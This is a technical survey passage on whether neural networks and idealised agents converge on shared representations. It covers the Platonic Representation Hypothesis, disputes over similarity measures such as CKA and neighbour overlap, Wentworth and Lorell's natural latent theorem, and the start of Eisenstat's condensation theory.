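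Brains and networks could still share abstractions. If they do, it is unlikely to be because they use the same optimiser, so we would learn more about the world from a close match between a brain and a network than from a match between two networks trained in the same way.

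## Large vision and language models compared

A network that learns only from pictures and one that learns only from text have different inputs and objectives, so a match between their representations is harder to attribute to a shared training method than a match between two runs of one network. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reported such a match. It proposes that networks converge on a statistical model of the reality behind their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. This is the best-known empirical claim of convergence between large models. It is close to the Universality Hypothesis, but it concerns the distances between inputs in a model's representation and makes no claim about separate concepts such as speed and temperature.

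### Neighbours of pictures and neighbours of captions

Huh and colleagues compared the models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each combination of a vision model and a language model, they took these steps:

1. Give the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, and record one vector per input at every layer.
2. For each picture, find the ten pictures with the most similar vectors. For its caption, find the ten captions with the most similar vectors.
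3. Count how many picture–caption pairs are on both lists and divide by ten. The average over all 1,024 pairs is the *neighbour overlap*.
4. Do this for every combination of a vision layer and a language layer, and report the highest result.

Language and vision models overlapped more when the language model predicted text better, and also when the vision model was better. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.1 out of ten for random lists. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement blurred by noise or major differences. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more of the 19 classification tasks were also more similar to one another.

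Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to converge: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to contain the best solution, and networks favour simple solutions. Adding tasks can shrink the equivalence class of representations, but it doesn't remove the linear ambiguity. If each task has its own linear layer on top of the representation, those layers can compensate for any invertible linear change to it, however many tasks there are. Such a change can alter the distances between inputs, which are what Huh and colleagues compare. Agreement on distances would therefore have to come from simplicity or some other preference in training.

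### The argument for contrastive learners

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealised world made up of a sequence of separate events. Their contrastive learner learns to tell pairs of observations from nearby moments apart from random pairs. Much like the InfoNCE learner in Shi and colleagues' theorem, it ends up with inner products that equal the pair's *pointwise mutual information* plus a constant. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of how many times more often two observations occur together than they would by chance.

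Suppose that the beach and the sea occur together four times as often as chance would have it. A learner that sees photographs gives them an inner product of ln 4 = 1.39, plus its constant. A learner that reads descriptions finds the same ratio, because each event has exactly one photograph and one description, so it arrives at 1.39 plus a constant of its own. The constants cancel in the formula for distances, so the two learners agree on the distance between any two events. This is an identifiability result for learners with different data, and the only ambiguity left is a rigid motion. It needs four assumptions:

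- the world consists of discrete events;
- each kind of observation matches events one to one, without noise or loss of information;
- both learners use a contrastive objective of this form and the same definition of "nearby", with unlimited data and perfect training;
- vectors with the required inner products exist, which is not true of every table of numbers.

Real captions violate the one-to-one assumption. Suppose a beach at dawn and a beach at noon are equally common events, both captioned "beach". If fishing boats occur with the dawn beach six times as often as by chance and with the noon beach twice as often, the photograph learner has the values ln 6 and ln 2, while the caption learner has only ln 4. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that models will agree only as far as their inputs share information. They found that longer, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

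Huh and colleagues' proof that suitable vectors exist covers only worlds in which different events occur together no more often than by chance, and at nearly equal rates. If there are 1,000 events and the log ratios between different events vary by as little as 0.1, each event's ratio with itself must be e^100 times the lowest ratio between different events. They call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) object that vectors in practice have at most about 4,000 dimensions, while the table of co-occurrences covers billions of data points, and nobody has shown that so few dimensions can reproduce it. They add that the table may differ between data sets and that language models aren't contrastive learners.

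One experiment on colours does fit the argument. Huh and colleagues computed which pixel colours occur close together in photographs, and separately took language models' vectors for 20 colour words. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

### Four measures applied to four pictures

Neighbour overlap is only one way to compare representations. Suppose that a network places four pictures at the corners of a rectangle, 6 wide and 2 high, with the cat below the dog on the left and the car below the truck on the right. Four measures can compare it with a second network:

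- *Neighbour overlap*, here with one neighbour per picture.
- *Mean canonical correlation*, which finds the best linear match between the two sets of coordinates.
- *CKA*, which makes a table of the inner products between all the pictures in each network, after moving their average to zero. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers.
- *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), here the rank correlation between the two networks' lists of distances.

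| Second network | Neighbour overlap | Canonical correlation | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rectangle, turned and doubled in size | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rectangle 2.2 wide and 2 high | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |
| Rectangle 2 wide and 6 high | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| Original rectangle with car and truck swapped | 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

Each measure has its own equivalence class, the set of changes to a representation that leave a perfect score perfect. For canonical correlation these are the invertible linear maps, as in the theorem by Roeder and colleagues. For CKA they are rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. For RSA they are the changes that preserve the order of all the distances, and for neighbour overlap they are the changes that preserve the lists of neighbours.

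*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which made CKA popular for comparing networks, shows that a measure unaffected by rotations and by rescaling each coordinate separately must be unaffected by every invertible linear map, because any such map is a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation. Which maps a measure should ignore depends on the purpose. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that batch normalisation, a common step inside networks, applies an invertible linear map that changes a network's behaviour, so perhaps a measure should detect such maps.

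Canonical correlation, the natural test of linear identifiability, is unreliable on small samples. If two networks both have at least 1,023 independent dimensions, some linear map matches them perfectly on 1,024 inputs, even if the captions are shuffled. A fair test would fit the map on some inputs and check it on others.

### Scores for shuffled captions

CKA has a milder form of this problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that unrelated representations have a CKA above zero, and that this chance level rises with their width. According to a formula that Shi and colleagues use, it is about 0.1 on 1,024 pairs if both representations have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.3 if both have 300. Depth also raises scores, because the highest of many layer comparisons tends to be higher even when all of them are noise. Larger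 models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores could rise with size even if their representations were no more alike.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions among the pictures and recomputing the highest score over all layers. They repeat this many times and set the new zero at the level that only 5% of the scores exceed. A perfect match still scores 1. If that level is 0.3, a raw CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.29.

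Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 pairs as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that compares only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are, and call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student.

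Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold lies near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, which may not be the best-matching pair. If one layer's effective dimension grows quickly with model size, calibration subtracts more from the scores of other layers as models grow. Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the average rank correlation between CKA and language-model size.

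| Language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence in global geometry remains an open question.

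Their results are not good evidence for global convergence either. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depend on whether one cuts off extreme values before comparing the vectors, as Huh and colleagues did. With that step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, and without it they were −1.00 and −0.92. So this step can reverse even the neighbour trend, which survived calibration.

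### Neighbours among a million pictures

Ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs cover about 1% of the data. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that neighbourhoods this large are too coarse to show that representations match in detail. A small collection may contain only one other car to match with a photograph of a car, so the vision model and the language model both choose it. In a large collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make, and these usually belong to different image-caption pairs.

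The 1,024 inputs were kept as queries, but their neighbours were sought in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and OpenLLaMA, a language model, fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. With one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so not every pair of models shows such a fall. When the neighbourhood was always 1% of the collection, the overlap between the vision model and the language model stayed stable. Better language models tended to have higher overlap with DINOv2, but this tendency disappeared among a million pairs with ten neighbours and returned when the neighbourhood was 1% of the collection.

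Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on up to 16,384 pictures, with the median overlap between vision and language models falling from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew. They attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the query. This reinterprets Koepke and colleagues' result more than it rebuts it. Koepke and colleagues also say that a fixed number of neighbours tests finer detail as the collection grows, and both groups agree that vision and language models share much less at fine scales than at coarse ones. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds hardly changed as the collection grew, so such copies agree even about close neighbours.

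Koepke and colleagues then tested whether the gap between vision and language models arises because captions leave out most of a picture. They wrote captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between vision models. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but only up to 100 to 250 words. It reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by RSA. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

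Some of their results fit this conclusion poorly. RSA within single ImageNet classes, which measures agreement on fine detail, reached 77–85% of the level for vision models. RSA between class averages, which measures agreement on coarse structure, reached 84% (0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar vision models). Relative to vision models, then, the models agreed about as well on details as on categories in this test.

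They also checked whether the trend reported in 2024 had continued in 55 language models. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models didn't follow the line drawn through the older ones, and the overlap with DINOv2 levelled off. When they measured it by text prediction or commonsense questions, the trend partly continued. They used the same vision model throughout, so a better one might still raise the overlap, although the largest DINOv2 model showed the same pattern.

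### Spanning trees and an ordering of measures

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and compares only *which* inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares *how strongly* they are related. To separate the two changes, You, Jang and colleagues use a global measure that compares only which inputs are related. For each network, they link the closest two inputs, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any pair that is already connected through other links. This produces a *minimum spanning tree*, which connects all n inputs with n − 1 links. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

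This score also rose with model size after calibration. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models. You et al. conclude that models converge globally in their structure but much less in their distances.

Shi and colleagues show that the two measures mostly record the same thing, which could explain such a high correlation. The procedure always includes the link from an input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. Across 136 pairs of models, these links made up about 88% of those that the trees shared. The two models in a pair shared more of the remaining links than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this overlap grows with model size. Spanning trees are therefore weak evidence for global convergence.

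To compare distances, You and colleagues put both networks on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight that falls as its lengths in the two networks diverge, at a rate set by a tolerance τ. If the two lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The average score for spanning trees fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5% of its original value at these settings, and the score for neighbours fell almost identically. Weighting can only lower the scores, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also faded as the tolerance tightened. The same happened with 143 pairs of a video model and a language model.

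Shi and colleagues put the measures in order of strength. From strongest to weakest, two networks can agree on:

1. all distances;
2. all distances up to a common scale, which gives a CKA of 1;
3. the order of all distances, which gives an RSA of 1;
4. for each input, the order of the others by distance;
5. each input's list of nearest neighbours.

Agreement at any level implies agreement at the levels below it. The third level also determines the spanning tree, but the tree cannot be derived from the neighbour lists, or the lists from the tree. Huh and colleagues give an idealised argument that learners agree at the top level, but they measure agreement at the bottom level. Several of the disputes above are between people who measured different levels and drew conclusions about convergence in general.

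This ordering applies only to perfect agreement, and real scores are far from perfect. In the rectangle example, swapping the car and the truck left CKA at 0.99 but cut RSA to 0.5, even though a perfect CKA guarantees a perfect RSA. Canonical correlation doesn't fit into the ordering, because a perfect canonical correlation doesn't imply any of the five levels.

Vision and language models differ in how they order distances, not only in how they scale them. In theory, the two contrastive learners learned the same order on differently stretched scales. Shi and colleagues tested whether this was also true of vision and language models by fitting the best increasing function from one model's distances to the other's. It removed at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a linear function did.

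### Sparse attributes as the common part

Bangachev and colleagues propose that the shared part of two representations is a list of attributes. A picture of a red car has the attributes "red" and "car" in any model. Each model represents the picture as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, using its own directions and weights. The representation also includes noise, which is larger for things the model has rarely seen. If the directions are nearly at right angles to each other and the noise is small, inputs with many attributes in common are close together in every model. Distances can still differ between models because the weights differ. The theory therefore predicts that models agree on neighbours without agreeing on geometry, which is what Gröger and colleagues found.

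They tested it on 30 representations from text, image and combined models. Three results bear on the theory:

- They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation and computed neighbour overlap from the sparse codes. The overlap was usually higher than for the original vectors, especially between pictures and text.
- Subtracting each model's average vector raised the overlap for all pairs of models.
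- Language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The loss was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be for ordinary sampling error.

The result on sparse codes doesn't show that the dictionaries match, because neighbour overlap doesn't compare their entries. Two autoencoders can divide up the attributes differently, as Paulo and Belrose found for autoencoders trained on the same network, and still give inputs the same neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues also dropped entries that were active on more than 10% of inputs. This may have some of the same effect as subtracting the average, so part of the improvement could come from removing what all inputs have in common.

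### From similarity scores to identifiability

A similarity score compares two particular models on a particular sample, whereas an identifiability theorem covers a whole model class. The softmax theorem doesn't apply to a vision model paired with a language model, because the two predict different things. Dhimoila and colleagues note that most recent methods for aligning representations implicitly assume instead that one latent space generates every kind of data, and that training recovers it up to some class of transformations. If this were true, we would expect a high similarity score, but a high score could also have other causes.

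One possible explanation for the agreement is the data. People wrote the Wikipedia captions to go with the pictures, and chose both what to show and what to mention. Two models could agree because they both learned people's habits in making these choices.

Another is the training recipe. The vision models that Huh and colleagues compared with language models were all transformers, like the language models. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures with captions, overlapped more with the language models than the other vision models did, and lost some of that overlap after further training on image classification. Shi and colleagues' small networks differed even in their nearest neighbours when they were trained with different contrastive objectives. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) reports that recurrent networks' representations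 grouped by architecture, under both CKA and a form of canonical correlation. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

Agreement can also come from how it is measured, through the measure's chance level, the choice of layers or the preparation of the vectors. Shuffling the captions can control for chance, but not for the effect of a shared training recipe. To separate that effect from the effect of the data, one would have to compare the scores of models trained with the same recipe on different data and with different recipes on the same data.

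Some critics doubt that even a perfect alignment score would support the claim that representations converge to reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of data, but objects that Huh and colleagues define "reality" as a probability distribution over events, which representations can't converge to because it isn't a representation. The idealised argument offers a more definite endpoint, the table of how often events occur together, but only for a world that meets its assumptions.

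*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older problem from the philosophy of mind, the *disjunction problem*. If some internal state occurs when an animal sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in the dark, correlations alone don't settle whether the state represents horses or "horses or cows in the dark". Two networks that both responded this way would have perfectly matching states, but the match wouldn't show which of the two the states represent.

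## Two Bayesian agents and the natural latent theorem

Work on the natural abstractions hypothesis has produced a convergence theorem about idealised agents rather than trained networks. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they observe but may explain it with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

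### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob observe two quantities, X₁ and X₂, and each has a model with a latent, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- both models give the same joint distribution P(X₁, X₂);
- both agents divide their observations into the same two parts;
- each agent's latent accounts for the whole connection between the parts, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) in that agent's own model.

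Wentworth and Lorell call the third property *mediation*. The independence only has to hold in the agent's model, so the theorem doesn't assume that any true factors generated the data.

A raffle ticket has two halves with the same number, one for the buyer and one for the organiser. Let X₁ be everything about the buyer's half, including its creases, and X₂ everything about the organiser's half, including its stains. If the creases are unrelated to the stains, the number is a mediator, because someone who knows it learns nothing more about one half by looking at the other.

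A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The ticket number and its last digit are redundant, but a crease in the buyer's half is not.

A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. The ticket number is a natural latent. The last digit alone is not a mediator, because the two halves still share the other digits. The number together with the creases is not redundant, because the organiser's half doesn't reveal the creases.

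### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central step is a theorem about any two latents over the same observables. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. Intuitively, Λ is the only link between X₁ and X₂, so whatever appears on both sides must be in Λ. For latents with separate values, the proof is short:

1. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λ′ with probability 1.
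2. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. For any value v, P(Λ′ = v | λ) is therefore P(f₁(X₁) = v | λ) · P(f₂(X₂) = v | λ), which is P(Λ′ = v | λ)².
4. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. So for each λ, exactly one value of Λ′ has probability 1, and Λ determines Λ′.

The theorem also has an approximate version. It measures errors by the entropy H(Y | X), the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs to specify Y. Suppose that X₁ leaves ε₁ bits of Λ′ open, that X₂ leaves ε₂ bits open, and that X₁ and X₂ still share ε₀ bits of information given Λ. Then

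H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₀ + ε₁ + ε₂.

To see why, suppose someone knows Λ and then observes X₂. At most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′ remain. They learned at most ε₀ + ε₁ bits about Λ′ from X₂, because X₂ gave them at most ε₀ bits about X₁, and X₁ leaves at most ε₁ bits of Λ′ undetermined.

### What Alice can guarantee

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, so hers is a function of his. Their agreement on observables matters because redundancy is a property of the distribution of X₁ and X₂. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) in Alice's model, the same must be true in Bob's.

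The converse also holds, so natural latents are the only mediators with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold in this case, Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂, which makes it redundant. In the raffle example, if Alice's latent were the number plus the creases and Bob's were the organiser's half, Bob could not work out the creases.

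This result is informative only if Alice's latent is a mediator. Otherwise, her latent could be a constant, which contains no information but satisfies the guarantee because it is a function of every latent.

A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

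### Two batches of a thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin. Carol considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails came up more often), and flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches of flips are X₁ and X₂.

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is almost redundant, because X₁ determines it exactly and X₂ usually reveals it too, since the batches tend to have the same majority unless the bias is close to ½. A thousand flips determine the bias to within roughly 0.03, so about 6% of the possible biases are close enough to ½ to leave the median uncertain by about a bit. This gives an estimated error of 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

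Counting this error for both observables bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since X₁ has no error, the finer bound above gives 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.04 bits. Someone who knew the bias could correctly guess the first batch's majority about 98.7% of the time.

The median is far from being a natural latent, though. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, because if the first batch has 900 heads, the second probably has about 900 too. The median accounts for less than one of these bits and leaves about 2.9 unexplained.

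A coin's bias explains all the correlation between two batches of its flips, but neither batch determines the bias. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a post from July 2026, calculates how much information about the bias one batch misses. Adding the second batch doubles the sample and halves the variance of the estimate, which adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the batches are. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls, which is fair if the error is small compared with the information that the batches share. But that information grows slowly with batch length, and would be only about 8.9 bits with a million coin flips per batch.

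### When a natural latent exists

Two observables X₁ and X₂ have an exact natural latent only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the observables are independent given that common value. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this condition to information theory from the 1970s and shows how easily small changes break it. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, except that a fresh toss sometimes replaces the copy. Then only constant functions of X₁ and X₂ always agree, but X₁ and X₂ are still dependent, so they have no exact natural latent.

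| Chance of a fresh toss | Information that each observable determines exactly | Shared information | Error if the latent is a copy of X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1% | 0 bits | 0.955 bits | 0.045 bits |
| 10% | 0 bits | 0.714 bits | 0.286 bits |

At 1% noise there is no exact natural latent, but a copy of X₁ is a good approximate one. At 10% noise, the copy's error is 40% of the shared information.

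Gaussian observables never have an exact natural latent, except in the trivial cases where they are independent or perfectly correlated. If the latent mediates exactly and the correlation is ρ, at least one observable must lack at least ½·log₂(1 + ρ) bits of information about the latent, which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. Allowing imperfect mediation can reduce the largest error, but it still approaches 0.21 bits in the same limit.

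For example, the two observables that learners A and B explained with rotated Gaussian factors have a correlation of 0.71 and half a bit of mutual information. By the formula in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, every latent over them has an error of at least 0.14 bits, more than a quarter of their mutual information. The natural latent theorem therefore guarantees very little agreement between the two learners, which fits the earlier finding that the data don't favor either learner's factors.

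Other systems come much closer to the condition. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a gas at equilibrium. Each of two separate chunks gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk provide almost no other information about the other chunk. Similarly, if a random process keeps some quantity constant while thoroughly mixing everything else, that quantity is approximately natural between an early state and a late one.

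### How the guarantee differs from identifiability

Identifiability theorems usually restrict both learners to a narrow model class, such as linear mixing or a softmax over inner products. This theorem doesn't fix the number of latent dimensions, the shape of any distribution or the form of the mixing. Bob's model can be any model with a mediating latent, and only Alice's latent has to be natural. This is a considerable advantage for comparing people with networks, because the two probably don't share any of the narrower classes. The process that generated the data can also replace Bob's model, so if the observables are independent given some cause, Alice's natural latent is a function of that cause.

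But the theorem requires the agents to divide their observations in the same way. Suppose X₁ is the first digit of the raffle number, as printed on both halves, and X₂ is the last digit. If the digits are independent, the only natural latent is a constant, even though the tickets haven't changed. The division also has to suit the concept. A single atom of a dog could just as well belong to a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant over atoms, but it may be nearly redundant over two photographs of the same dog. The error bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them into a few large chunks.

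The equivalence class is also much larger than in the softmax theorem, because two natural latents over the same observables need only be one-to-one recodings of each other. Alice could store the ticket number as printed while Bob stores it encrypted, and there may be no linear map between the two. A readout trained on Alice's latent could fail completely on Bob's.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't separate concepts that the same observations reveal. If two observations of a rotating gear both reveal its speed and its temperature, the pair (speed, temperature) is a natural latent, but so is the pair (speed + temperature, speed − temperature). Other observables can separate the two concepts. Two thermometer readings of the gear share its temperature but not its speed, and two short films share its speed but not its temperature. The theorem could therefore support subclaim 1b, that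 abstractions are roughly discrete, if there were an argument that different learners divide the world into observables in the same few ways. Real scenes also involve many latents that connect different groups of observables, which the theory of condensation addresses.

Finally, Bob has a concept only in a weak sense if all we know is that it is a function of his latent. If he memorised every detail of the buyer's half, his latent would determine the number, even though he might never have noticed it. The theorem does not limit how hard the number may be to extract. To conclude that the agents share concepts, we also need a reason for Bob to keep little more than the natural latent.

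Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend towards the smallest mediator. They also argue that a system that has to reason reliably when any one input may be missing should track redundant information. Both claims are plausible, but they are about how real systems develop, and the theorem doesn't prove them.

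### Agents that agree only approximately

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not small disagreements about the observables. Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit, which they knew from a counterexample in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In the counterexample, a sender puts a random million-bit message into a line that either works perfectly or is broken and produces random bits. X₁ is the message sent, and X₂ is the message received.

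- Alice is almost sure that the line is broken, and gives a working line a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. An empty latent is natural for her to within about a billionth of a bit.
- Bob is almost sure that the line works, and gives a broken line a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The message itself is natural for him, to within a similar error.

The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. A longer message would increase this difference without changing the divergence. As with the classifiers whose labels swapped places, a bound on the KL divergence doesn't usefully bound the difference between latents.

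Fifty bits is a large divergence, but the problem remains when the divergence is small. Suppose Bob assigns only a 0.1% probability to the line working, while Alice still assigns 2⁻⁵⁰. The divergence is then below 0.04 bits in either direction. Bob still has a nearly natural latent that contains the message whenever the line works. His latent carries about 1,000 bits on average, while Alice's carries none.

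In the original example, it seems right that Alice and Bob should have different latents, since they believe very different things about the line. But trained networks and people agree only approximately, and the KL divergence, which ordinary training minimises, doesn't show whether their remaining disagreements are like Alice and Bob's.

The agents could also choose the latent "the message if both ends match, and nothing otherwise". It is nearly natural for both of them, although it almost always contains nothing in Alice's model and almost always contains the message in Bob's. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) proves the related result that a latent is natural over each distribution in a mixture if it stays natural over the mixture when the proportions change.

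An addition to the post on tiny mixtures gives a more general bound, but only for one noisy latent, which consists of a fresh copy of each observable, drawn at random from that observable's distribution given the others. The divergence between two agents' versions of this latent is at most the divergence between the agents multiplied by the number of observables, which is about 100 bits for the million-bit line. The post calls this bound mediocre.

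Wentworth and Lorell also get around the problem with a version of the theorem for *Solomonoff inductors*, idealised predictors that look for the shortest programs that could have produced their data. It replaces probability distributions with strings of data, and entropy with the length of the shortest program. A latent mediates if it forms part of a nearly shortest description of all the strings together, and is redundant if it forms part of a nearly shortest description of each string separately. A short program can then compute any redundant latent from a mediator. If an agent's description is a few bits longer than the shortest one, the guarantee weakens by a similar number of bits.

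This version avoids the counterexample because the agents no longer have distributions to disagree about. But instead of agreeing on predictions, they must have the same data, divided into the same strings, and condition on the same background knowledge. A person and a network don't have the same data either. The result is also hard to test because nobody can compute the shortest programs exactly. For ordinary probabilistic agents, the gap appears to remain open in general.

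### Noisy latents and the withdrawn proof

The definition of redundancy above, introduced in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), requires each observable to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell previously used *stochastic* natural latents, which may contain noise. Stochastic redundancy requires that X₂ add no information about the latent once X₁ is known, and vice versa. The ticket number together with an unrelated coin toss satisfies this condition, although neither half of the ticket reveals the toss.

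An early 2025 draft by Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic latents, which give a weaker guarantee because one agent's latent is only a noisy function of the other's. When the conditions hold exactly, one can always remove the noise and keep a deterministic natural latent. If this also worked for approximate latents, requiring determinism would lose almost nothing.

In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof of this. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw, and Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the proof when they couldn't repair it. The translation theorem still holds, because it assumes deterministic latents from the start, but without the proof there is no assurance that it covers every case where a stochastic natural latent exists.

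*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported partial results, some of them for latents that are always available. A constant, for example, has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that the observables share. A copy of X₁ mediates perfectly, and its only error is the uncertainty about X₁ that remains when X₂ is known.

Lorell closed the gap in August 2026 with a computer-checked proof in Lean that he developed with language models. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most a constant C times the total for any stochastic latent. The first proof had C = 1,771. Others have since reduced C to 96, shown that it must be at least 1.948, and extended the result to any number of observables.

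The size of C determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. In the coin example, the bias has a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of about half a bit each, for a total of about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but a constant latent has an error of only 3.9 bits. Lorell expects the best value of C to be between about 2 and 5. If C were 2, the guarantee for the coin would be 2 bits, about half the information the batches share.

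## Two agents and the theory of condensation

The natural latent theorem compares two agents using a single latent that accounts for everything their observations share. Sam Eisenstat's paper *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers many latents at once, each of which may connect a different group of observations. It studies how to divide information into pieces so that an agent can answer questions about any part of the data without reading much else, and proves that two agents who both do this well end up with nearly the same pieces.

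### Notebooks at an information desk

In a review also titled *Condensation*, Demski (2025) compares the theory to running an information desk. Visitors come with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag for any of them. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, it is better to put the equations in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects. If they were copied into both subjects' notebooks, the clerk would fetch more text whenever a visitor asked about both. If everything were in one big notebook, the clerk would fetch more whenever a visitor asked about only one.

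In the formal theory, the questions are *given variables* X₁, …, Xₙ, which serve as the observables, and the notebooks are latents. The tags are the *contribution relation*, which specifies the given variables that each latent helps to determine. Y_A is the latent that contributes to exactly the variables in the set A. Each set has only one latent, and many of these latents may be empty. Together, the latents that contribute to a given variable must determine it exactly.

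A query is a set B of given variables. Its *conditioned score* is the number of bits one has to read to answer it:

score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | the latents above Y_A), where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B.

The latents above Y_A are those whose sets strictly contain A. Anyone who reads Y_A reads them too, so Y_A doesn't need to repeat their information. The score for a query B can't be lower than H(X_B), the entropy of the variables in the query, because the latents read for B determine those variables. A condensation is *perfect* if the score equals H(X_B) for every query B.

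### Three diaries

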